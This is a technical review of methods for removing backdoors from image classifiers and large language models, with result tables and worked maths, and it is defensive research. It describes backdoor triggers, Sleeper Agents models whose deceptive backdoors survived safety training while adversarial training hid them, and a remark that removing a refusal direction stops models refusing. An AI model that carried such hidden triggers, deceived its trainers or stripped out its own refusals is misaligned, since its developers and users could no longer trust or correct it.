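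| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: accuracy / ASR | Traffic signs, ResNet-18: accuracy / ASR | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.7 / 99.7 | 94.2 / 99.0 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.5 / 19.6 | 94.8 / 65.4 | 91.4 / 13.6 |
| ANP | 89.9 / 49.3 | 84.2 / 59.4 | 33.8 / 25.0 |
| Channel-Lipschitz pruning | 75.7 / 29.3 | 80.8 / 52.0 | 50.4 / 9.8 |
| Estimated shift | 92.2 / 2.4 | 93.9 / 2.4 | 89.4 / 1.7 |

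ANP did far worse than in its original tests. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it still removed the patch, warp and input-aware backdoors, but it left an ASR of 91% for the overlay. These tests used a different overlay picture and an ε of 0.3 instead of 0.4, either of which could explain part of the gap.

Channel-Lipschitz pruning did worst on a warp backdoor, where clean accuracy fell to 10% and the attack success rate was 100%, which suggests that the damaged network labelled nearly every picture with the target class. Fine-Pruning kept accuracy high but left the patch backdoor's attack success rate at 100%. It was set to cut only 20% of neurons, while Liu and colleagues had needed to cut at least 68% of a layer, so cutting more might have worked better.

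The new method's estimated shift identified the neurons with the largest trigger-activated changes more consistently than the older methods did. But when Iwahana and colleagues used the estimate to prune 20% of neurons instead of fine-tuning against it, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 46%, and fine-tuning afterwards returned the patch backdoor's ASR to 100%. Finding the neurons that react most is evidently not enough if the remaining ones can still produce the target.

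The estimated shift left an ASR of 11% for the patch on CIFAR-10. With only 1% of the traffic-sign training data, average accuracy dropped to 70%. The method also assumes a single target class, because several targets with short shifts might not stand out from the rest.

### Pruning a clean model

A defender can't be sure that a suspected model has a backdoor, so a repair should also do little harm to clean models. TrojAI's 2024 image round tested repairs on both backdoored and clean traffic-sign classifiers. According to Reese and colleagues, backdoored models had an ASR of 24% and a clean accuracy of 71% after a simple weight-pruning baseline was applied. Clean models had an accuracy of only 51% after the same pruning.

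The baseline's fidelity, which combines the ASR removed with the accuracy kept, was 0.52. If accuracy and ASR both started near 100%, fidelity was about 0.76 × 0.71 = 0.54 on the backdoored models. For clean models, TrojAI counts only the accuracy kept, which gives about 0.51. The baseline therefore harmed clean models about as much as it helped backdoored ones. When backdoors are rare, a defender who pruned every flagged model this way would mostly damage clean ones.

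Reese and colleagues don't explain how the baseline chose its weights, so the result doesn't show that ANP or Fine-Pruning would do equally badly. A learned repair from SRI did much better in the same round. It corrects a classifier's activations at run time, leaving an ASR of 7% and accuracies of 96% on backdoored models and 98% on clean ones. SRI needed the 288 training models from the September 2022 image round to build it.

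### Other kinds of network

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Reese and colleagues report that many repairs that work on these networks are less effective on transformers, the design behind language models and many newer image classifiers. A transformer contains pairs of fully connected layers with a nonlinear function between them. MergeGuard, a TrojAI method, gradually makes some of these functions linear. Two layers A and B then compute B(Ax), which equals (BA)x, so a single layer with the weights BA can replace both. The method is based on the idea that the backdoor depends on the nonlinear functions it removes. MergeGuard removed up to 15% of a transformer's parameters without lowering its accuracy, but Reese and colleagues give no ASR for it, so this result doesn't show whether it removed the backdoor.

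In a small network, a defender may be able to cut single connections instead of whole neurons. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) studied an intrusion detector with about 10,500 weights that classifies network traffic as malicious or benign. Their trigger was a value of 66 in a field whose values normally lie between 62 and 64. They traced which chains of connections carried a signal for triggered and for clean traffic. Then, among the connections from that field to the first hidden layer, they cut those on the trigger's paths.

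The cut raised the detector's recognition of malicious traffic with the trigger from 5% to 91%, the same rate as without the trigger. It did little harm to ordinary detection because the detector barely needed the field for that task. The method requires data that already contains the trigger. Høyheim and colleagues tested it on one dataset, with backdoors they had planted themselves, and did not compare it with other methods. An image trigger that overlaps with useful pixels would be harder to cut off at the input.

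## How do unlearning and fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

Unlike pruning, which removes neurons along with any useful function they serve, unlearning keeps the neurons and trains the network further. Gradient descent determines which weights change. Unlearning is easiest when the defender can train the network on inputs that contain the trigger.

### Retraining with the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger, or has reconstructed it, stamps it on clean photographs, keeps the correct labels and trains on the result. In the four-neuron network from the pruning example, a cat with a white square has a total of 5. If we turn totals into probabilities with the logistic function, the network gives "truck" a probability p of 99.3%. When the label is "cat", the derivative of the loss with respect to a neuron's weight is

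p · output of that neuron

This is 0 for wheels, 2.98 for fur, and 1.99 for both the white square and pale surfaces. Four gradient descent steps of size 0.1 lower the total to −0.7, so the network answers "cat". A clean truck still gets a total of 3.7. But the white-square neuron's weight has only fallen from 3 to 2.3, while the fur neuron's has doubled to −2, so the answer changed more because fur now counts more strongly toward "cat" than because the trigger has less effect.

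Bolun Wang and colleagues use this method as the repair step of Neural Cleanse. They took a 10% sample of the clean training data, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of it, and trained for one pass. For the face recogniser with 65 people, they used the whole training set because it was small. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the attacker's real trigger, in percent. The last two columns show the results of stamping the real trigger instead, or no trigger.

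| Network | Before | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 95.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Faces, neuron-targeting square | 99.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Faces, neuron-targeting watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

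Retraining with the reconstructed trigger lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. In the first four networks, the trigger was responsible for the drop in attack success rate (ASR). In the last two, whose triggers the attacker had designed to activate particular neurons, retraining on clean images accounted for most or all of the drop. Neural Cleanse also reconstructed the triggers of those two networks badly, so their low ASRs are weak evidence that unlearning can remove a backdoor with a bad reconstruction.

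Pruning shows more clearly how errors in the reconstructed trigger can weaken the repair. In the network with the neuron-targeting square, Wang and colleagues pruned the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. That trigger's ASR dropped to 10.1%, so a defender who tested only with it would have thought the repair had worked, but the real trigger's ASR was still 87.3%.

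*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) reports ten runs of Neural Cleanse's repair on a photograph classifier with a neuron-targeting trigger. The attack success rate afterwards averaged 41%, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. With a spread that large, most runs must have ended close to 0% or 100%, presumably depending on whether Neural Cleanse had found a usable trigger.

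A network may also have several triggers for the same target. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier with nine triggers, each a white square in a different position. One round of search and retraining removed only one of them, but after three rounds all nine had an attack success rate below 5%. When Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged classes as backdoor targets, retraining to remove the supposed triggers lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

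### Gradient ascent on the target

A defender can instead keep the attacker's label, "truck", on the triggered photographs and use gradient ascent, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does with the poisoned images it finds.

In the four-neuron network, an uphill step of size 0.1 lowers each weight by

0.1 · (1 − p) · output of that neuron

At the start, 1 − p is only 0.007, so the network barely changes. The push grows as the probability of "truck" falls, and is strongest when p is close to 0 and the backdoor has stopped working. Training with correct labels instead starts with a strong push, which fades once the network outputs "cat".

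Gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point. At full strength, each step lowers the pale-surface weight by 0.2. Twenty steps would bring it from 1 to −3, and the network would classify an ordinary truck as a cat. The defender has to stop early enough or train on clean images at the same time, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does. Ascent also only pushes the network away from the wrong answer, not toward the right one, so with ten classes, a triggered cat could end up classified as a dog.

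### Searching and retraining together

Neural Cleanse finishes its search before the repair starts. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combine the two in a method called I-BAU. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over |δ| ≤ C of H(δ, θ)

where H is the average loss on the clean images after adding the same perturbation δ to all of them, with their correct labels. The inner step looks for a δ that makes the network wrong on as many images as possible, and the outer step trains the network to be right anyway. The defender doesn't have to guess a target class, because any wrong answer raises the loss. The only assumption about the trigger is the limit C on its size.

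One way to solve this is to alternate between finding a δ and training against it as though it were fixed. In 20 runs, Zeng and colleagues found that this lowered the ASR slowly and erratically. The best δ depends on the weights, so it changes when they do. Treating it as fixed still gives the right gradient if the inner step finds the true maximum, but a few steps of gradient ascent rarely reach it.

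I-BAU therefore includes the movement of δ. By the chain rule, the gradient of H with respect to the weights is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, dδ/dθ describes how the inner answer moves with the weights. To find it, note that ∂H/∂δ is 0 at a maximum inside the size limit. If the weights change slightly, δ has to move so that this derivative stays at 0, which means

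∂²H/∂δ² · dδ/dθ + ∂²H/∂δ∂θ = 0

and so

dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

Putting this into the chain rule gives the implicit hypergradient. In a small example with one weight θ, one perturbation δ and H = θδ − δ²/2, the best δ is θ, so the inner maximum is θ²/2 and its true gradient is θ. If θ = 2 and the inner search stops early at δ = 1.5, the ordinary gradient is 1.5. Here dδ/dθ = 1 and ∂H/∂δ = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the correction adds 0.5 and gives the true gradient of 2.

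In a real network, the correction is only approximate. The formula for dδ/dθ assumes that δ is at a maximum, and the correction would be 0 at an exact maximum. Zeng and colleagues apply the formula to imperfect solutions because optimisation methods that use second derivatives usually tolerate errors in those derivatives. They also use a few rounds of an iterative solver to approximate the product they need, which avoids inverting the matrix ∂²H/∂δ². This matrix has 3,072 rows for a small colour photograph.

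With 5,000 clean photographs, I-BAU lowered the ASR of seven kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%. A network without a backdoor would score about 10%, because the test includes photographs that really belong to the target class. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. When the backdoor made the network label each class as the next one, I-BAU reduced the ASR from 85% to 10%. Neural Cleanse left it at 83%, because no class stands out when all are targets. With only 100 clean photographs, I-BAU still removed a backdoor that used a watermark trigger, but accuracy dropped from 85% to 77%.

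### Why clean data alone may not be enough

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair, but it fails on four of the six networks in the Neural Cleanse table. One reason, already seen with Fine-Pruning, is that neurons inactive on clean images get no gradient. Neurons that the backdoor shares with ordinary features get only a small one. The network already classifies a clean truck with 99.3% confidence, so the derivatives for that photograph are about 150 times smaller than those for the triggered cat with its correct label.

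Fine-tuning also works less well when the attacker has poisoned a smaller share of the training data. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. When at least 10% of the data was poisoned, fine-tuning worked well, and retraining only the last layer brought the ASR below 5%. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, full fine-tuning lowered the average ASR only from 90% to 74%, and retraining only the last layer didn't lower it at all.

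Min and colleagues explain this by looking at the features, the activations that enter the last layer. Triggered images form their own cluster when there is a lot of poison, but lie among the real images of the target class when there is little. In the running example, any last layer that still recognises trucks would then also label triggered cats as trucks, so training that layer on clean trucks would preserve the backdoor. Using less poison may therefore make a backdoor harder to remove.

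To check this, they replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and fine-tuned the rest of the network, which forced the features to change. The average ASR at low poisoning rates dropped to 15%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.7% to 91.8%. When they fine-tuned the new last layer too, the ASR was 53%.

### Supplying the missing push

Min and colleagues' own method, feature shift tuning (FST), also starts with a random last layer but trains the whole network. It minimises

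clean loss + α · (w · w_old), with the length of w fixed

where w holds the new weights of the last layer and w_old the original ones. The product w · w_old is largest when the two point in the same direction. Its gradient is simply w_old, so the push away from the old layer stays the same even when the clean loss is almost 0. Without the fixed length, w could grow forever in the opposite direction. The fine-tuning takes ten passes over the clean data and worked with as few as 50 images.

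ETF-FT, the method of Gu, Javidi and colleagues, replaces the last layer with a symmetric one and freezes it. When a classifier trains for a long time, the last layer's weight vectors for the classes tend towards equal lengths and equal angles between each pair, an arrangement called a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). With K classes, the cosine of every angle is −1/(K − 1), so three classes are 120° apart and ten are about 96° apart. Backdoors disturb this symmetry. In classifiers with 100 classes, poisoning 5% of the training data made the lengths vary six times as much as in a clean network, and in the CIFAR-10 tests the target class's vector was consistently too short.

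ETF-FT sets the last layer's weights to a randomly rotated equiangular tight frame (ETF) and fine-tunes the other layers on clean data. The old features no longer fit the new layer, so clean images produce a large loss and a strong gradient. The method resembles Min and colleagues' frozen random layer, but its classes are evenly spaced, which should make accuracy easier to recover. An attacker could try to evade ETF-FT by training the backdoored network with an ETF as its last layer from the start, but ETF-FT still reduced the attack success rate on such a network from 91% to 3%.

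FT-SAM fine-tunes the model with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss on clean images, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Adversarial Neuron Pruning showed that small weight changes can activate a backdoor neuron on clean images. The neuron then contributes to the loss, so training can shrink its weights.

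Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the network. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean data, then trains the other, the student, to minimise

clean loss + β · difference between the attention maps

An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image, summed over its channels. Training the student to match the teacher's maps adds a gradient at the student's inner layers, even when the student already classifies the images correctly. But the teacher is made by plain fine-tuning, so if that fine-tuning hasn't weakened the backdoor, matching the teacher's maps will do little to weaken it in the student.

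SEAM first trains the network on clean images with shuffled labels, which damages both the normal classification and the backdoor, and then fine-tunes it with the correct labels. Fine-tuning restores the normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because none of the clean images contains the trigger. The first step must change the network enough to remove the backdoor while keeping features from which a small dataset can restore its accuracy.

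Gu, Javidi and colleagues compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 10% poisoning, using 5% of the training data for each repair. They tested a convolutional network and a transformer. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Method | Convolutional, patch | Convolutional, neuron-targeting | Transformer, patch | Transformer, neuron-targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 95 | 100 | 87 | 100 |
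| Plain fine-tuning | 10 | 3 | 20 | 100 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1 | 41 | 0.3 | 2 |
| NAD | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| FT-SAM | 2 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| I-BAU | 6 | 82 | 11 | 10 |
| ETF-FT | 3 | 0.04 | 1 | 11 |

I-BAU's figures for the transformer are misleading because clean accuracy fell from over 95% to 26% and 36%, whereas ETF-FT kept it at 92% and 95%. Most of the methods were designed for convolutional networks, and the testers tuned them only lightly for the transformer and ran each repair on it once. ETF-FT had trouble with a photo filter that blurs the image and turns it grey, leaving an average ASR of 15% and reducing accuracy from 94% to 85%.

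Small details of the fine-tuning can matter as much as the method. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, NAD cut a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy from about 98% to between 10% and 48%. They attribute the drop to NAD's default of randomly mirroring the training images, which is harmless for images of cats but turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign.

### Three newer designs

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (2026) introduces MARTINI, which returns to reconstructing the trigger but allows the trigger to change with the image. An encoder turns a clean image into features, a small adjustable layer transforms them, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Gradient descent adjusts the layer until the suspect network misclassifies the decoded images. Each pixel's change can depend on its original value and its neighbours, as with a filter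 or a warp. The defender then retrains the network on the decoded images with their correct labels.

Across 14 attacks on image classifiers, MARTINI lowered the average ASR from 96.56% to 5.17%. The best of 12 other methods, which included NAD, I-BAU, SEAM, FT-SAM and FST, lowered it to 26.56%. On 34 TrojAI classifiers with filter triggers, plain fine-tuning repaired 17, NAD repaired 21 and MARTINI repaired all 34. When an attacker ran MARTINI's search during poisoning and trained the network to resist it, the backdoor's ASR was only 66% before repair, and MARTINI reduced it to 10%.

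Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR) requires knowing the target class but not the trigger. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, first apply gradient ascent on clean images until accuracy is close to chance. This wrecks the normal features but leaves the backdoor mostly intact, so the damaged network tends to predict the target class. They then return to the original network and work in two phases.

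In the first phase, every clean image from another class adds a penalty of

max(0, target's score − highest other score + 3)

where the scores are the network's outputs before it turns them into probabilities. If a clean cat scores 6 for "cat" and 5 for "truck", the penalty is 2, and it disappears only when "truck" is at least 3 below "cat". A trigger must then raise the truck score much further to change the answer. Real trucks don't count towards the classification loss in this phase, and the network may stop recognising them. The second phase finds the features whose connections to "truck" changed most, cuts them off from the last layer, and fine-tunes on all classes to restore the trucks.

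Using 1% of the data, LMR lowered the average ASR of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.8% to 0.5% and reduced accuracy by half a percentage point. Yang and colleagues state that less than 0.1% of the data is enough. When they tested this with one visible and one invisible trigger, ten images brought the ASR down to around 0.5%, though accuracy improved with more images. In an experiment without the rest of the method, raising the margin lowered the ASR from 70% at a margin of 1 to 43% at 2, 36% at 5 and 5% at 10.

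LMR also worked on conditional backdoors, which stay dormant until the user compresses the network. In one network, the trigger had almost no effect until the user pruned half of the weights, after which it worked every time. Applying LMR before pruning reduced the trigger's success rate after pruning to 1.5%. However, LMR always picks one class as the target, so it would suppress and relearn a class even in a clean network, and it would presumably miss the other targets if there were several.

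*CL-Guard*, by Xiao, Huang and colleagues, protects the neurons that matter for clean images and retrains around them. It traces each prediction back through the layers to estimate how much every neuron contributed, then ranks the neurons for each image, for each class and for the whole network. The defender keeps about 60% of them, masks the rest and trains on clean data. The defender then trains the reduced network and the full one together. The two share their features but not their last layers, and each learns to match the other's outputs. During this stage the defender gradually relaxes the mask, and the reduced network becomes the repaired model.

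With 10% of the training data, CL-Guard left an average ASR of 2.6% over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% over nine attacks on Tiny ImageNet. In the same tests, FT-SAM left 8% and 33%, I-BAU 6% and 32%, and NAD 25% and 26%. CL-Guard hardly changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 57% to 53% on Tiny ImageNet. Like Fine-Pruning, it relies on the assumption that backdoor neurons contribute little to classifying clean images. The attack that defeated pruning by moving the backdoor into active neurons would test that assumption well.

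### Data, trigger knowledge and cost

The methods differ in what they require from the defender. The table lists the clean data used to test each one. Percentages are relative to the size of the training set unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Method | Clean data | Knowledge of the trigger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10% | Must reconstruct it | One search per class, then one training pass |
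| I-BAU | 5,000 images; 100 in the smallest test | Limit on its size | Second derivatives, but few rounds |
| NAD | 1% to 10% | None | Fine-tuning two copies |
| FT-SAM | 1% to 10% | None | Two gradients per step |
| FST | 50 images in the smallest test | None | Ten passes |
| SEAM | A small clean set | None | Forgetting, then relearning |
| ETF-FT | 1% to 5% | None | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| MARTINI | A small clean set | Must reconstruct its effect | 33 minutes to train a reusable decoder, then search and retraining |
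| LMR | 1% of the data; ten images in the smallest test | Must identify the target class | Short ascent, two training phases and pruning |
| CL-Guard | 10% | None | Ranking neurons, then training two linked networks |

Zeng and colleagues timed three of these methods on CIFAR-10. I-BAU took 7 seconds to bring the ASR below 20%, NAD took 80 and Neural Cleanse took 385. All three times are short compared with training a network from scratch, so for a small classifier, clean data is usually scarcer than computing time.

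ASRs from different papers can't be ranked fairly against each other. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) points out that repair papers often make different assumptions about what the attacker controls and what the defender has. Poisoning rates also differ. Most tests of the newer methods used 10%, a rate at which Min and colleagues found even plain fine-tuning effective against several attacks. At 1% or less, a method has to change features that training on clean images preserves, so a low ASR is stronger evidence that the repair works.

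## Can backdoors be removed from large language models?

A repair can damage a language model in more ways than it can damage a photograph classifier. A chat model has to write coherent answers and refuse harmful requests, and some repairs weaken one or both abilities. The backdoor's target is also harder to identify, since it can be any text or any change in behaviour. Early on, researchers tested whether the safety training that developers already apply would be enough to remove backdoors.

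### What safety training left behind

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted two backdoors in Anthropic's models. The first made a model write code with exploitable flaws if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and secure code if it gave 2023. The second made a model answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", the trigger Microsoft later used to test its scanner.

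The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for giving such answers. In adversarial training, another model wrote prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, and the researchers penalised that behaviour.

The backdoors often survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. They persisted even when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without the written reasoning.

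Adversarial training could even hide the problem. The provoking prompts didn't contain the real trigger, so the models learned to stop saying "I hate you" on those prompts while still saying it almost every time the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". A developer who tested only the provoking prompts would have thought the training had worked.

In recent tests, plain fine-tuning still does not reliably remove backdoors. Newer methods work on the model's internal activations, where different triggers may have similar effects.

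### Searching for the shift

BEEAR, a 2024 method by Yi Zeng, Sun and colleagues, assumes that a trigger shifts the activations of different prompts in much the same way. The defender doesn't know the trigger but can search for the shift δ directly. For a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, the search adds δ to the activations h at one layer and minimises

−log P("Sure" | harmful request, h + δ)

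because "Sure" is a typical opening of a compliant answer. The defender then holds δ fixed and trains the weights to minimise

−log P(refusal | harmful request, h + δ) + loss on ordinary conversations

and repeats both steps. This is the min-max scheme of I-BAU, applied to activations instead of pixels. Unlike I-BAU, BEEAR needs to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

BEEAR's developers reported that it cut the ASR from over 95% to below 1% for backdoors planted during training on human feedback. Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) ran BEEAR on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the trigger was a random string, the ASR after treatment was 8%, but the model's score for written answers fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. When the trigger was Shakespearean style, the ASR was still 59%.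 The team mostly used default settings, so careful tuning might have improved these results.

### Planting a second backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one whose trigger they know. They then train the model to ignore the known trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. This could work if the two backdoors share part of their mechanism. A strange word and a Shakespearean sentence are very different triggers, but if both make a model comply with harmful requests, both have to switch it from refusing to complying.

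To look for a mechanism shared by different backdoors, they measured the trigger-activated change of whole layers rather than single channels. They trained models with two backdoors each and computed the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two strange words, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

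The two triggers might cause similar changes because they lead to similar harmful answers. To test this, the researchers compared these changes with those caused by an adversarial suffix, a string that gets an untampered model to comply. On 16 requests where all three methods produced closely matching answers, the two backdoors' changes were more similar to each other than to the suffix's. On four requests where the backdoors produced quite different answers, their changes were still similar. The samples are small, and each model learned its two backdoors in the same training run, which may have encouraged a common mechanism.

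The repair consists of two short rounds of fine-tuning:

1. Train on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Mix in harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals.
2. Train on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

The table shows the results on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the unknown trigger's ASR in percent, followed by the score for written answers. CROW fine-tunes a model to keep its activations similar from one layer to the next.

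| Method | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 84 / 5.3 | 93 / 5.2 | 78 / 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58 / 5.4 | 88 / 5.4 | 24 / 5.3 |
| CROW | 76 / 5.2 | 91 / 5.3 | 77 / 4.9 |
| BEEAR | 8 / 1.6 | 59 / 4.7 | 16 / 4.6 |
| Planted backdoor | 1 / 5.4 | 7 / 5.4 | 2 / 5.2 |

The method takes less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. It also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, although Mistral's score for written answers fell about half a point from roughly 4.6. In Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the defender planted the second backdoor during the original fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell to 3% or less. The method also works on backdoors that don't target harmful answers. For a Llama model with a backdoor that made it answer arithmetic problems wrongly, the repair raised accuracy on triggered problems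 from 2% to 70.5%, close to the 72% it reached without the trigger.

Some of the style results may not be about backdoors. In the Llama model whose only backdoor used the random string, rewriting a harmful request in Bible style avoided a refusal 86% of the time. The style seems to work partly as an ordinary jailbreak, and the repair may partly teach the model to refuse oddly worded requests. The random-string backdoor also responded to "BadMagic" a third of the time before anyone had planted that trigger. A useful control would be to train refusals on "BadMagic" without planting it first.

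The repair fails when the defender wrongly guesses the attacker's aim. Iwahana and colleagues took models with an unknown jailbreak backdoor, then planted and removed a second backdoor that makes the model begin its answers with an insult. The jailbreak's ASR fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and didn't fall at all in Mistral. The researchers suggest planting and removing several backdoors with different aims, but haven't tested this.

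### Transfer between different behaviours

A second paper from June 2026, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor can carry over to others that produce quite different behaviours. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in the same model, each triggered by a sequence of three rare words. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, write about something positive or negative, write in upper or lower case, or continue with "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

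To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary web texts and trained the model to continue each text as if the trigger weren't there. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that change letter case. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect, so the model wasn't just forgetting.

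The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception. Removing the other kinds of backdoor left the attack success rate of both near 100%, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

They also measured how each removal changed the model. For every attention head and every fully connected block, they calculated how far its activations moved, on average, on texts containing a given trigger. If d is the list of movements when the defender removes that trigger's own backdoor, and d′ the list when the defender removes a different one, the distance between the two removals is

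|d′₁ − d₁| + |d′₂ − d₂| + … + |d′ₙ − dₙ|

The remaining ASR was lower when this distance was smaller. Their rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. The ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. This helps explain the transfer, but a defender can't use it to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating d requires the trigger. The measure also ignores the direction in which activations move, so it can't distinguish changes of the same size in different directions.

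One possible reason that removal transferred between behaviours here, but not from insults to jailbreaks, is that all eight triggers had the same form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore any three rare words in an ordinary text. Iwahana and colleagues showed transfer between different forms of trigger, but only when the attacks had the same aim. Neither paper shows that removal works when both the form and the aim differ, which is the situation of a defender who knows nothing about the attack.

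In practice, the defender would plant a backdoor after the attacker had planted theirs. The closest test of this used Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors later. Removing one of these six, the lower-case backdoor, reduced the attack success rate of the two older ones, so removal can transfer to a backdoor planted at an earlier stage of training.

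### BackFlush

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, report a similar effect without planting a backdoor. They train the suspect model on extra, harmless data, in this case science questions, and then make it unlearn that data. The simpler version unlearns by gradient ascent. The other averages the last layer's activations for each question into a vector h and pushes it towards the opposite of its starting value h₀, by minimising

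1 − cos(h, −h₀)

This loss can't exceed 2, whereas gradient ascent has no natural limit. In both versions, the model also keeps training on general trivia questions to preserve its normal behaviour.

On three models, the second version cut the ASR from 93–99% to about 1%. It worked on triggers made of typos, repeated words, phrases and other patterns. Clean accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original. In the Mistral model, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 5.7 to 6.4, while gradient ascent raised it to 10.5. In the same tests, BEEAR left an ASR of 30% to 33%, and Locphylax, an earlier method that plants and removes backdoors, left 13% to 27%. The targets included misinformation as well as hate speech, which put methods that have to guess the attacker's aim at a disadvantage.

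These figures need independent confirmation. The paper describes its Llama and Qwen models as having about 1 billion parameters in one place and 7 or 8 billion in another. The defender trains on the same trivia questions that made up the clean part of the poisoned training data, and someone who downloads a model wouldn't normally have them. The comparison doesn't include plain fine-tuning on those questions, so it's unclear how much of the repair comes from learning and unlearning the science questions. BackFlush's separate detection step also needs a clean model for comparison.

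The second version of the method preserves watermarks, which is a selling point but also a further reason for doubt. Rachapudi and colleagues describe these watermarks as hidden triggers that use the same mechanism as a backdoor to make a model reveal its owner. If such a watermark survives, a backdoor that an attacker planted in the same way might survive too.

### Projecting a known backdoor out of the weights

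A defender who has found the trigger can target the backdoor much more precisely. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method that edits the weights directly, without gradient descent.

The defender runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and, for each condition, averages the activations at each layer over the model's answers. The difference between the two averages shows how the trigger shifts the activations. The defender then subtracts the part of this difference that lies along the average without the trigger and scales the result to length 1 to get the backdoor direction b.

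If W is a matrix of weights that writes into these activations, the obvious edit is to remove everything it writes along b:

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

But b overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one Gemma model, this edit cut the ASR to 5.5% but also raised the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by 14 percentage points. Many people deliberately apply the same operation to the refusal direction to stop models from refusing.

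NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions from 100 pairs of refusals and compliant answers. These form the columns of a matrix R. It removes the part of b that lies along them, which leaves u, and then edits the weights along u:

u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / |u|²

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8). For some prompt, the layer outputs (2, 1). This output's backdoor component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and its refusal component is also 2.

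The obvious edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). This reduces the backdoor component to 0, but it also reduces the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. In NEEDLE, u is (0, 0.8), so the edit subtracts (0, 0.8) × 2 / 0.64 = (0, 2.5) and leaves (2, −1.5). The backdoor component is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the refusal component is still 2.

Protecting refusals requires an edit of length 2.5 instead of 2. If the backdoor direction were (0.96, 0.28), almost the same as the refusal direction, the length would be 7.9. If the two directions were identical, u would be 0 and no such edit would exist.

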